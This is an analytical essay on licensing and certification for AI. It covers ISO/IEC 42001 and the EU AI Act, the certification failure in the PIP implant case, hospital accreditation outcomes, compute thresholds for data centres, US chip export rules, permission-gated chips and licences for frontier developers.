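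Under the EU's AI Act, a company can gain a "presumption of conformity" by following a harmonised standard, which means authorities assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence against it. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission has not listed ISO/IEC 42001, so a certificate to it creates no such presumption.

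The Act and 42001 also differ in substance, since the Act's requirements for high-risk systems concern the dangers each system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, while 42001 concerns how an organisation manages AI in light of its own objectives. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality-management standard, prEN 18286, to fit the Act. A 42001 certificate may still help a company prepare for the Act, since much of the paperwork overlaps.

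### When strangers bear the risk

Even an accurate certificate changes a company's behaviour only if the company gains by having it or loses by not having it. Cihon and colleagues report that voluntary schemes can succeed without regulation where customers want the certificate, and that failing an assessment should leave a company significantly worse off. Both conditions are easiest to meet when the customer is the one at risk. For example, a hospital that might buy a faulty scanner has a strong reason to ask for proof that it works.

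Suppose a safety measure would cost an AI developer $1 million and prevent $10 million of expected harm. If the developer's customers would suffer all of that harm, they should be willing to pay enough extra to cover the cost, given a certificate that proves the measure is in place. If they would suffer only 5% of it, the measure is worth $500,000 to them and the developer loses money by adopting it. In general, self-interested customers will pay for a measure only if *sH* > *c*, where *H* is the harm prevented, *s* is the customers' share of that harm and *c* is the cost. Society gains whenever *H* > *c*. If someone started a pandemic with a model's help, the developer's customers would suffer only a tiny share of the harm.

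The best evidence against this argument comes from pollution, which also mainly harms strangers. ISO 14001 is a voluntary standard for environmental management. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which certified companies were more likely to have real environmental practices in place, and companies with those practices performed better environmentally. These are correlations, and cleaner companies may be more likely to apply. But around 2000, Ford and General Motors also told their suppliers to get certified, even though the suppliers' pollution mainly affected other people. A certificate can therefore protect strangers if a powerful buyer insists on it, whether for its reputation or for another reason.

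Governments are the most obvious buyers to require certification, because they buy a lot of software and are supposed to act in the public interest. They could make certification a condition of every government contract. Gervais Ducouret and Iranfar claim in *From regulation to innovation* that procurement teams in healthcare, infrastructure and government increasingly demand evidence of certification. This is weak evidence, because they give no figures and Iranfar works for CertX, a certification company. Procurement rules also put no pressure on a developer that doesn't want government contracts, and they may cover only the version that the government buys.

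An insurer that has to pay for harm a developer does to third parties also has reason to demand a certificate, or to charge more without one. American fire insurers similarly backed the testing of electrical goods in the 1890s, at what became Underwriters Laboratories. But an insurer pays only for harm for which its client is legally liable, and only up to the policy's limit. If the limit is $1 billion, an accident that does $50 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $1 billion. The premium will therefore reflect the risk of moderate accidents much better than the risk of catastrophes.

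The certifier does not carry the risk either. The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 required certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. A note explains that this covers only damage from failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability.

Lawmakers can also make developers liable for harm to strangers, which gives developers a reason to prevent it and to collect evidence of their care. A law can give certified companies some protection from lawsuits. Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to companies that discovered and corrected a violation and complied with a recognised framework, and it named ISO/IEC 42001 as one. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a task force working on changes to the law.

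This kind of protection would make certificates more popular, but it rewards the developer for having the certificate, whether or not the model is safe. If the certificate is wrong, people harmed by the model may lose their claim for compensation. Legal protection therefore makes sense only where certification is accurate and its requirements reduce harm, and nobody has yet shown that this is true for the most advanced models.

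The remaining option is to make certification compulsory. Cihon and colleagues report higher compliance in mandatory schemes, although voluntary ones are sometimes better value for money. Even a compulsory certificate can be false. Thousands of women received breast implants from a manufacturer that had been wrongly certified.

### The certified breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants in Europe under EU rules that required outside assessment. It appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to audit its quality system. At some point PIP began filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. According to *Poly Implant Prothèse silicone breast implants*, doctors were reporting unusually high rupture rates by 2007, but the French regulator did not act until 2010. Several European countries then banned the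 implants.

TÜV's auditors visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence from them. PIP had one production process for the auditors and another for its customers, an extreme case of symbol-substance decoupling.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that if TÜV had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have found that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the certifier's duties were.

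According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), a certifier in TÜV's position had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or look through the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the certifier's involvement was meant to protect patients, but left to national law the question of when a certifier that culpably failed in its obligations would owe them compensation. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, describe this as firmly returning the question to the national courts.

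The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in 2021, in a case brought by other women, a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent. The EU had already tightened its rules in the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires certifiers to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its products.

Under the court's rule, certifiers must act on evidence, but a certifier that never looks at devices or invoices is unlikely to find any, so its duty to investigate may never arise. An AI developer could likewise show its auditors careful records of some training runs and leave out others. Auditors who agree their dates with the client and read only the client's own records would probably miss this. Schmitt's remedy would work here too. An auditor could compare a developer's invoices for rented computing power, or better still the compute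 provider's copies, with the list of training runs.

### Do accredited hospitals have healthier patients?

PIP is a single dramatic case, so it can't show how often certification works. American hospitals provide much more data. Their "accreditation" is what ISO/IEC calls certification of an organisation. To receive payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, a hospital must either pass inspections by a state agency or obtain accreditation from an approved private body. About three-quarters pay for accreditation, mostly from the Joint Commission.

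*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 privately accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed. The study used more than 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over, for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery. It adjusted for the patients' age, sex and other illnesses, and for differences between the hospitals such as size and location.

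| Outcome | Privately accredited | State-inspected | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.03 |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.99 |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | <0.001 |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.75 |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | <0.001 |

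The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if there were no real difference. Because the researchers made four main comparisons, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by four and required a P value below 0.0125. The difference in deaths from medical conditions did not meet this threshold, and Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. That conclusion is a little too strong, because their estimate of four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of one to eight, is weak evidence for a small benefit. However, the state-inspected hospitals were more often small and rural and more often had no intensive care unit. If the adjustments did not fully account for these differences, any benefit from accreditation may be even smaller.

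The choice of private body made little difference either. Death rates from medical conditions were 10.1% at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and 10.3% at those accredited by its competitors (P = 0.18). *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, a 2026 comparison of the Joint Commission with one competitor, DNV, found a significant difference in one of 24 outcomes, deaths from heart failure. At the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one such difference in 24 comparisons.

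Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected to using death rates as the test and argued that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. He pointed to a count in which only 35 of 170 earlier studies had neutral, mixed or negative results. A 2021 systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, was also more favourable. Of the 24 studies of patients' outcomes it covered, 15 found benefits, five found no benefit and none found overall harm. In some of the studies, hospitals that complied closely with the standards had lower death rates than those that complied poorly. This may mean that the standards work, or only that well-run hospitals are good both at following standards and at keeping patients alive.

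Both groups of hospitals in Lam's study had inspections. State inspectors came every year without warning, while the Joint Commission came every 18 to 36 months. Without a group that nobody inspected, the study can't show whether inspection itself helps. It does suggest that hospitals which pay a private body get results much like those of hospitals under government inspection, and that would matter to a legislature choosing between private certifiers and public inspectors for AI.

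Lam and colleagues also note that hospital inspectors focus more on staffing, policies and procedures than on whether patients do well. Auditors working to 42001 similarly focus on process. Researchers could check the hospital inspectors' work against millions of patient records, but there is no comparable record of the harm that AI developers have caused or avoided.

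## Compute services and data centres

A government that controls large data centres has some control over the AI developers who rely on them. The United States already uses chip export licences to control some data centres abroad. Licences for data centres in general, wherever their chips come from, are still proposals.

### One licence for the site and another for the training

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is one of the few proposals to name a threshold. ControlAI, a campaign group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes into regulators that can grant and revoke licences. Cloud providers and data centres with a capacity above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and carry out know-your-customer checks. These checks establish who the customers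 are and, in some versions, what they use the service for. Developers would need a separate licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP.

Under ControlAI's proposal, if a developer broke the regulator's prohibitions, for example by building a system that improves other AI systems, the regulator could take away its licences, delete its systems and seek criminal charges. The proposal is much less specific about what would happen to a data centre that loses track of its chips or accepts a customer's false name.

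*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) showed how such licences might fit together, using Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need a licence for the high-performance data centres where it wanted to allow training. OpenAI would apply for a licence to develop a model in one of those licensed data centres, and later for a second licence to offer the finished model to customers.

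Smith starts with the data centre mainly because of the risk of theft. A rival country could steal a model from a poorly secured site during training, before a licence that applied only at deployment took effect. Earlier licences could therefore require secure buildings and hardware, limits on access to the model's weights, and programmes to detect disloyal employees.

The example works well partly because Microsoft and OpenAI are separate companies. Microsoft could lose its licence for letting an unlicensed developer use its data centres, so it would have a reason to check OpenAI's licence. Google, however, trains its models in its own data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a company should not escape the rules by calling its computing "internal". But records that Google has to keep about itself don't provide an independent check. The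 regulator would have to inspect the data centres of companies like this itself or send an outside assessor.

### How big is a site of 10^17 FLOP/s?

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at the numerical precision common in training. ControlAI's threshold therefore comes to about 100 chips. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so 13 servers would be enough to require a licence.

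Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of their maximum speed. A site exactly at the threshold would then need

10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about eight years,

to do the amount of work for which ControlAI would require a training licence. To finish in 90 days (7.8 × 10^6 seconds), a developer would need

10^25 ÷ (7.8 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 3,200 chips.

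This may be too low. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which scales down to about 6,000 for 10^25 FLOP. They assume 34% utilisation, and their figures imply a lower top speed for each chip. On either estimate, the site that needs a compute licence is dozens of times smaller than one that could finish the training run in a few months.

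Other rules and proposals set higher thresholds. A US export rule of November 2026 sets its threshold at 12 million in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Anthony Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, published by Keep the Future Human, would require developers to report on any model that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP/s. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, required reports on clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s with fast internal connections.

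| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s | Time for that many chips to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's compute licence | 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 8 years |
| US export rule, November 2026 | 12 million TPP | 750 | 13 months |
| Aguirre's reporting duty | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 10 months |
| Biden's executive order (rescinded) | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 3 days |

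A threshold of 100 chips would cover universities, banks and start-ups as well as the large cloud companies. None of the smaller sites could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP before its chips were obsolete. If the purpose is to find where such runs happen, the threshold is at least 30 times too low.

A better argument for a low threshold is that a thief with a stolen model needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it. Another is that a developer might try to avoid the rules by spreading one training run over 33 sites with 99 chips each. This would be difficult at present because, as Heim and colleagues note, training a large model requires chips that are physically close together, but it may become easier. ControlAI does not specify whether a cloud company with 20 sites of 50 chips each would count as one provider above the threshold or 20 sites below it. The US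 export rule deals with this problem by adding up "linked data centers" that pool their resources.

Any threshold in FLOP/s also covers smaller sites as chips improve. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 H100s but only about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, a difference that probably reflects less precise arithmetic as well as faster chips. By that estimate, ControlAI's threshold would be ten B200s. The AI Safety Board that ControlAI proposes could raise the threshold, and would have to do so regularly.

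Registration of a site with 100 chips would give the regulator most of the information it needs, namely who has the chips and where they are. A full application, with a review and inspections, makes more sense for sites with thousands of chips. If small sites also had to apply, the regulator would spend much of its time on university computer rooms.

### What a provider knows about its customers

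Know-your-customer checks come from banking, where governments have long required banks to identify their clients and report suspicious payments. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers could do something similar for AI. They note that there are far fewer providers able to support the most advanced training than there are banks.

Providers already hold much of the necessary information because they have to bill their customers. A provider that knows how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, can calculate the most computing the customer could have done. Measurements of power use, chip activity and traffic between machines can improve the estimate, and can probably also show whether the customer is training a large model or running a finished one.

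A developer could split a 90-day run into three 30-day stages and rent 3,200 chips from a different provider for each stage. Each provider would see only a third of the total computation, which may be below the legal limit, but would also see a customer using 3,200 chips at once, which few customers do. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers estimate the rate of computing as well as the total.

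It is much harder for a provider to find out what a customer is training. Heim and colleagues found that providers cannot currently check which data a customer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. Customers would have good commercial reasons to object to giving that access. Some newer chips have protected areas that might one day let a customer prove one fact about its work while keeping the rest secret, but nobody has fully tested them for this purpose.

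Following Biden's executive order, the US Department of Commerce proposed in 2024 requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The proposal would also have required them to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP. A government advisory committee objected that identifying all foreign customers would do little against cyberattacks and would harm privacy and American competitiveness.

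The proposal did not cover American customers, although an American developer can also train a dangerous model. It also gave the government no clear power to stop a foreign customer's training run on the grounds that the model might be misused later. The proposal's future is doubtful now that the executive order is no longer in force. However, the export rule of November 2026 introduced customer checks for some overseas data centres.

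### Chips that stop without permission

An operator can ignore a licence on paper, at least until somebody finds out. Several researchers have therefore proposed chips that need regular permission to keep working. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) sets out a design that manufacturers could ideally add to chips they have already sold, by updating the firmware, the basic software that controls the chip. It works as follows:

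1. The regulator writes a message that names one chip and states how much work it may do, and signs the message with a secret cryptographic key.
2. The chip checks the signature, which nobody without the key can forge, and checks that the message contains its own identification number.
3. It also checks that the message has a higher serial number than any it has used before, so the owner cannot use the same permission twice.
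4. The chip keeps count of its work and halts when it has used up its allowance, unless the owner has supplied a new message.

The design relies on the chip's ability to count clock cycles, the ticks that pace its operations. For a chip running at 1.5 billion ticks per second, a 30-day allowance would be about 3.9 × 10^15 ticks. The count measures roughly how long the chip has been running but not what it is used for, so a hospital and a weapons programme would use up their allowances at the same rate.

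*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version, in which an expired permission might slow the chip down instead of stopping it. The paper suggests using such permissions for chips exported to countries where theft or smuggling is likely. Aguirre points out that if each permission covers only a small amount of work, withholding the next one works as an off switch.

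These permissions are licences in the legal sense only if a public authority controls them and the law forbids running the chip without one, and neither condition is certain to be met. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the compute provider would issue the authorisation, while Aguirre assumes that the company selling the chips would do so unless governments chose another arrangement. Unlike a regulator, a company with this power could switch off its customers' chips for commercial reasons.

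The security is also imperfect, because someone with a chip in their own building can spend months trying to break its firmware. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents such measures as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not as a replacement for export controls.

### American export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, licenses exports of advanced chips. Before November 2026, suppliers needed a licence to send these chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply companies based in China and certain other countries, wherever the chips were going, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

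An export licence covers a transaction, so it gives the government limited control over what happens after delivery. BIS also advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as companies there built data centres to serve customers in China.

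BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

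An overseas data centre that later starts serving such customers above the threshold also needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". This makes the export licence more like a licence to operate the site, at least for one kind of customer.

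Suppliers must ask the data centre about its customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre won't answer, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) read the rule as presuming that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a refusal to answer as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. On either reading, a data centre that keeps its customer list secret will have trouble buying American chips. The data centre may also need to know who its customers' customers are, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle it to that information.

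Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, regardless of who will use them. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved organisations.

The rule's legal basis may be weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS earlier supported a bill called the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. BIS now claims that a control already in force covered some of these rental arrangements, and has advised companies that violated that control to report themselves. The November rule is binding but interim, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

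### Approving the data centre or testing the chips

Until November 2026 the United States could also approve overseas data centres in advance, under the data-centre validated end-user programme that BIS created in 2024. Operators could apply to BIS, which reviewed matters such as their security and customers. Suppliers could then send chips to approved operators without a licence for each order. The new rule abolished the programme, according to Holland & Knight and Katten.

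This was the closest thing the United States had to a licence for the overseas site itself. Operators had a lasting reason to behave well, because losing the status would make every later order harder. BIS can still consider an operator's record when it decides on each licence, but the operator no longer has a general approval to protect.

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows BIS to judge applications case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. For example, the total computing power of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has supplied to American customers.

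Another condition of the licence is that an independent test laboratory in the United States must check every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory certifies that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated, and it may test a representative sample that it chooses itself. The licence therefore includes product certification, which suits chips well because they are copies of one design.

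The independent test covers the chips but not the data centre that will receive them. In its application, the exporter describes the site's physical security and the recipient's procedures for checking customers, and lists intended remote users from China and seven other countries. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the application by any method it considers appropriate, but the rule does not require an independent assessor to visit the site. The data centre, unlike the chips, will change, yet the evidence about it comes mainly from companies that want the sale to go ahead.

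### Security certificates and building permits

Cloud providers already undergo a good deal of security certification. The best-known American programme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), covers cloud services that handle federal government data. An independent assessor tests the service against a list of security requirements, and the government decides whether to authorise it. The provider must then keep supplying evidence, such as scans for weaknesses, because the service continues to change.

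FedRAMP's influence extends beyond the contracts that require it. According to Heim and colleagues, the United States has no formal certification for cloud providers that store arms-related data, but many choose an audit by a FedRAMP assessor anyway. But a provider can rent chips to private AI developers without FedRAMP authorisation, and an authorised provider may train models in a part of its cloud that the assessment didn't cover.

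The EU has been trying to create a common certification scheme for cloud security (EUCS). Its cybersecurity agency published a draft in 2020, and member states then spent years arguing about whether the highest level should be open to providers subject to foreign laws, including the large American companies. The EU had still not adopted the scheme in 2025.

Security certificates of this kind could reduce the risk that someone steals a model's weights. They do little to stop a customer from training a dangerous model, because they are meant to protect the customer's work from outsiders, including the provider's staff.

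Data centres also need permits for land, water and electricity. These can be hard to get, and a local authority can stop a project by refusing one. But officials consider matters such as noise, water supplies and grid capacity, so they treat two data centres with the same chips alike even if one trains chatbots and the other forecasts the weather.

Electricity records can still help a regulator find large sites. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so 3,200 of them need about 4.5 megawatts, which a grid operator would certainly notice. The 100 chips at ControlAI's threshold need only about 140 kilowatts and could go unnoticed in an ordinary office building. Malaysia plans to go further than a power permit by making data centres disclose their chip imports as well as their power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

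### One data centre and three events

Imagine a Malaysian company that runs a data centre near Kuala Lumpur with 1,000 H100s. It rents them to a range of customers, including a local hospital. Three things happen over the course of a year:

- The company installs another 1,000 H100s.
- A customer that claims to be an independent weather-research firm turns out to be training a chatbot on 800 of the chips for its hidden Chinese parent company.
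- An inspector discovers that former employees' passes still open the server hall.

The table shows what each instrument would do if it applied to this site. The first row combines ControlAI's licence with the security conditions Smith recommends.

| Instrument | The site doubles its chips | The customer lies | The inspector finds the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute licence | The operator records the new chips and may need approval first | The regulator asks whether the operator made proper checks, and can revoke its licence if it didn't | The regulator can order repairs or suspend the licence |
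| Chips that need permission | The new chips stay off until each one receives permission | The chips run until their allowance ends | The regulator can refuse to renew the permissions |
| US export licence | The supplier needs a licence for the new chips | The operator needs a licence to continue, and may lose access to future chips | Usually nothing, unless the licence had a security condition |
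| Validated end-user status, before its abolition | The supplier could ship without a separate licence, within the terms of the approval | BIS could withdraw the status | BIS could withdraw the status |
| Proposed US cloud customer checks | Nothing | The operator might discover the false identity | Nothing |
| Security certificate | The assessor may need to review the change | Usually nothing | The operator repairs the fault or loses the certificate |
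| Power, water and land permits | The operator may need a larger power connection | Nothing | Nothing |

The new chips cut the time the site would need for a run of 10^25 FLOP from about 290 days to about 145. This doesn't trigger a new requirement under ControlAI's threshold, because the site was already ten times above it. A compute licence would need to state a maximum capacity, so that the operator had to go back to the regulator before exceeding it. The export licence does cover the upgrade, since the supplier has to apply again, but it wouldn't apply if the operator bought equivalent chips from a Chinese manufacturer.

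The customer's lie about its owners is much easier to detect than its lie about what it was training. An operator can look up who owns a company, though a determined owner can hide behind intermediaries. The operator would struggle to tell from power use and network traffic that the customer was training a chatbot, since modern weather forecasting also involves training large models. The American rule depends mainly on ownership. If the customer had been honest about its owners and lied only about a dangerous project, none of the instruments would have reliably caught it.

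Once a data centre operator learns what a customer is really doing, it can cut off that customer within minutes. A regulator that can only revoke the site's licence would also shut down the computers used by other customers, such as a hospital.

Chips that need permission to run could solve part of this problem, since the regulator could refuse to renew permission for the 800 chips and leave the others running. The operator would have to report truthfully which chips the customer was using and not secretly move the customer's work to others. With 30-day permissions, the customer might still have almost a month left when the regulator learned of the lie. One-hour permissions would shorten this delay, but a fault in the regulator's own computers could then switch off the hospital's chips.

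The old passes are the simplest of the three problems and show most clearly what each instrument is for. A security assessor should find them and insist that the operator cancel them, but the operator could refuse, lose its certificate and keep renting out chips. A regulator that could suspend the operator's compute licence could stop new training until the operator cancelled the passes. BIS could do little about the chips already in the building unless it had made security a condition of the export licence.

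### The dispute over enforcement

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that governments could not enforce licensing. People with bad intentions could ignore the requirement, and to catch them a government would have to monitor data centres for heavy users. As training became cheaper, it would have to monitor smaller and smaller users, which would take "increasingly draconian surveillance" and the cooperation of almost every country.

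Narayanan and Kapoor supported this with the example of Falcon, then one of the most capable models whose weights anyone could download. Its developers trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 chips in 60 days, which Narayanan and Kapoor estimated cost less than $1 million. The rental prices they give, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip per hour, imply a range of $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a price near the low end. But thousands of organisations could afford even the higher sum, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact price.

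An A100 performs about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so Falcon's cluster had a capacity of about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, just above ControlAI's threshold. The site would have needed a compute licence, but the training run, at well under 10^24 FLOP, was far too small to need a training licence.

The main reply is that people who ignore the law still need chips, which come from very few companies. Aguirre points out that only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan produces the vast majority of those chips, and a handful of companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them. A government could check compliance with a computing limit through these companies without watching every computer user. This reply is strong for a run that needs thousands of new chips, but weaker for one that needs a few hundred, which a buyer could collect second-hand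 or rent under several names.

The history of American export controls gives some support to both sides. The controls did make it harder for Chinese companies to buy the best chips; otherwise they would have had no reason to rent them in Malaysia. But the renting went on for years before BIS acted clearly against it, and it is far easier to find a data centre than to establish what a customer really wants it for. Well-funded companies looked for and found a gap in the rules, even though the supply of chips is so concentrated.

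Narayanan and Kapoor reply that falling costs will make any threshold less effective. They report that training an image-recognition system to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given level of image-recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He concedes that if the most capable AI systems followed the same trend, a limit on computing would not be useful for long.

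These rates give a rough estimate of how long ControlAI's threshold would last. A model that takes 3,200 H100s and 90 days to train would have to become 32 times easier to train before 100 chips were enough. That would take a little under four years at the rate in Aguirre's study, or about six and a half at Narayanan and Kapoor's rate if the whole saving came from needing fewer chips. Language models may not follow either trend, but even at half these rates the threshold would fail within the working life of a new data centre.

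The regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would end up licensing ordinary offices. Or it could keep the threshold near the amount of compute used to train the best models, so that only a few companies would ever need a licence. This is enforceable as long as those models need far more chips than everyone else has, and it makes sense if the main danger comes from abilities that no earlier model had. It doesn't help much if the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, because a model with that ability will eventually need few chips to train.

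Narayanan and Kapoor accept that licensing might "buy a few years", but regard this as a reason not to pursue it. Aguirre thinks the time would be valuable. A few years could be enough to improve defences against a particular danger, for instance by stockpiling vaccines or repairing vulnerable software. However, a compute licence does not by itself make anyone do that work.

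## AI developers and their laboratories

A data centre operator often can't tell what a customer is training. The customer, an AI developer, chooses the data, runs the tests and decides whether to carry on when a test goes badly. Licensing the developer puts the legal duty on the people who know most, although the regulator then relies heavily on what they choose to tell it.

### A licence to train

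*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early proposal. Its 24 contributors, who did not necessarily endorse every claim, included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper deals with "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It suggests that governments might require a licence to deploy such a model widely, and possibly another to develop one.

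Advocates of licensing gave several reasons for starting at the development stage. A model could be stolen or leaked before release, a risk that Smith's proposal for data centres also addressed. Developers also let their own staff and paid testers use a model long before the public can, so it may affect the world while it is officially still in development. Some developers may never release their model, preferring to use it themselves and sell what it produces.

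Before training begins there is no model to test, so a company applying for a licence has to show that it is fit to train one. Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring enough security to prevent theft, a register of risks and safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. ControlAI's proposal would require a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including how they would shut down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous.

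Before training, a regulator can check a company's security but not its forecast of what the model will be able to do. One remedy is to check again during training. Developers commonly save copies of a model as it trains, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest requiring them to test those copies for dangerous abilities. A licence could make these tests a hold point, pausing training until the model passes, as the Vogtle licence kept Southern Nuclear from using fuel until the plant had passed its inspections. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 6,000 H100s idle for a week would cost about $2 million, or 8% of the cost of a 90-day run on the same chips.

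Anderljung and colleagues offered two American precedents for licensing. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may fly them, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, follow security rules and accept inspections. The second comparison is closer, because holding a dangerous model, like holding a germ, creates a risk that it will be stolen or accidentally released. But officials can't list dangerous models that don't exist yet the way they list known germs and toxins.

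Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate. They warned that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

The evidence of harm is stronger now. According to the Illinois news outlet Shaw Local, Scott Wisor of the non-profit Secure AI told the state's legislators in May 2026 that three leading developers had reported that their own models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. Secure AI campaigns for regulation, but Wisor was citing the companies' own safety evaluations. It is harder to judge whether other approaches are inadequate, because the first American laws on the subject have barely started to operate.

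### Updates and revocation

Developers keep changing their models after training, to fix faults or add abilities. Guha and colleagues point out that a licensing authority would have to decide when an update is large enough to need a new application. ControlAI proposes a separate licence for anyone who builds on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the model's capabilities don't improve significantly. But nobody can know whether the capabilities have improved significantly until someone has changed the model and tested it.

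The amount of compute used to change a model is a poor guide to how much its capabilities improve. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering. The model did much better than earlier ones at mathematics and programming, and much of the gain came from additional training after the main run. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports industry estimates that this later training takes 10–20% of a model's training compute. For a model at ControlAI's threshold, 10% is 10^24 FLOP, far too little to need a training licence if the regulator counted it as a separate run.

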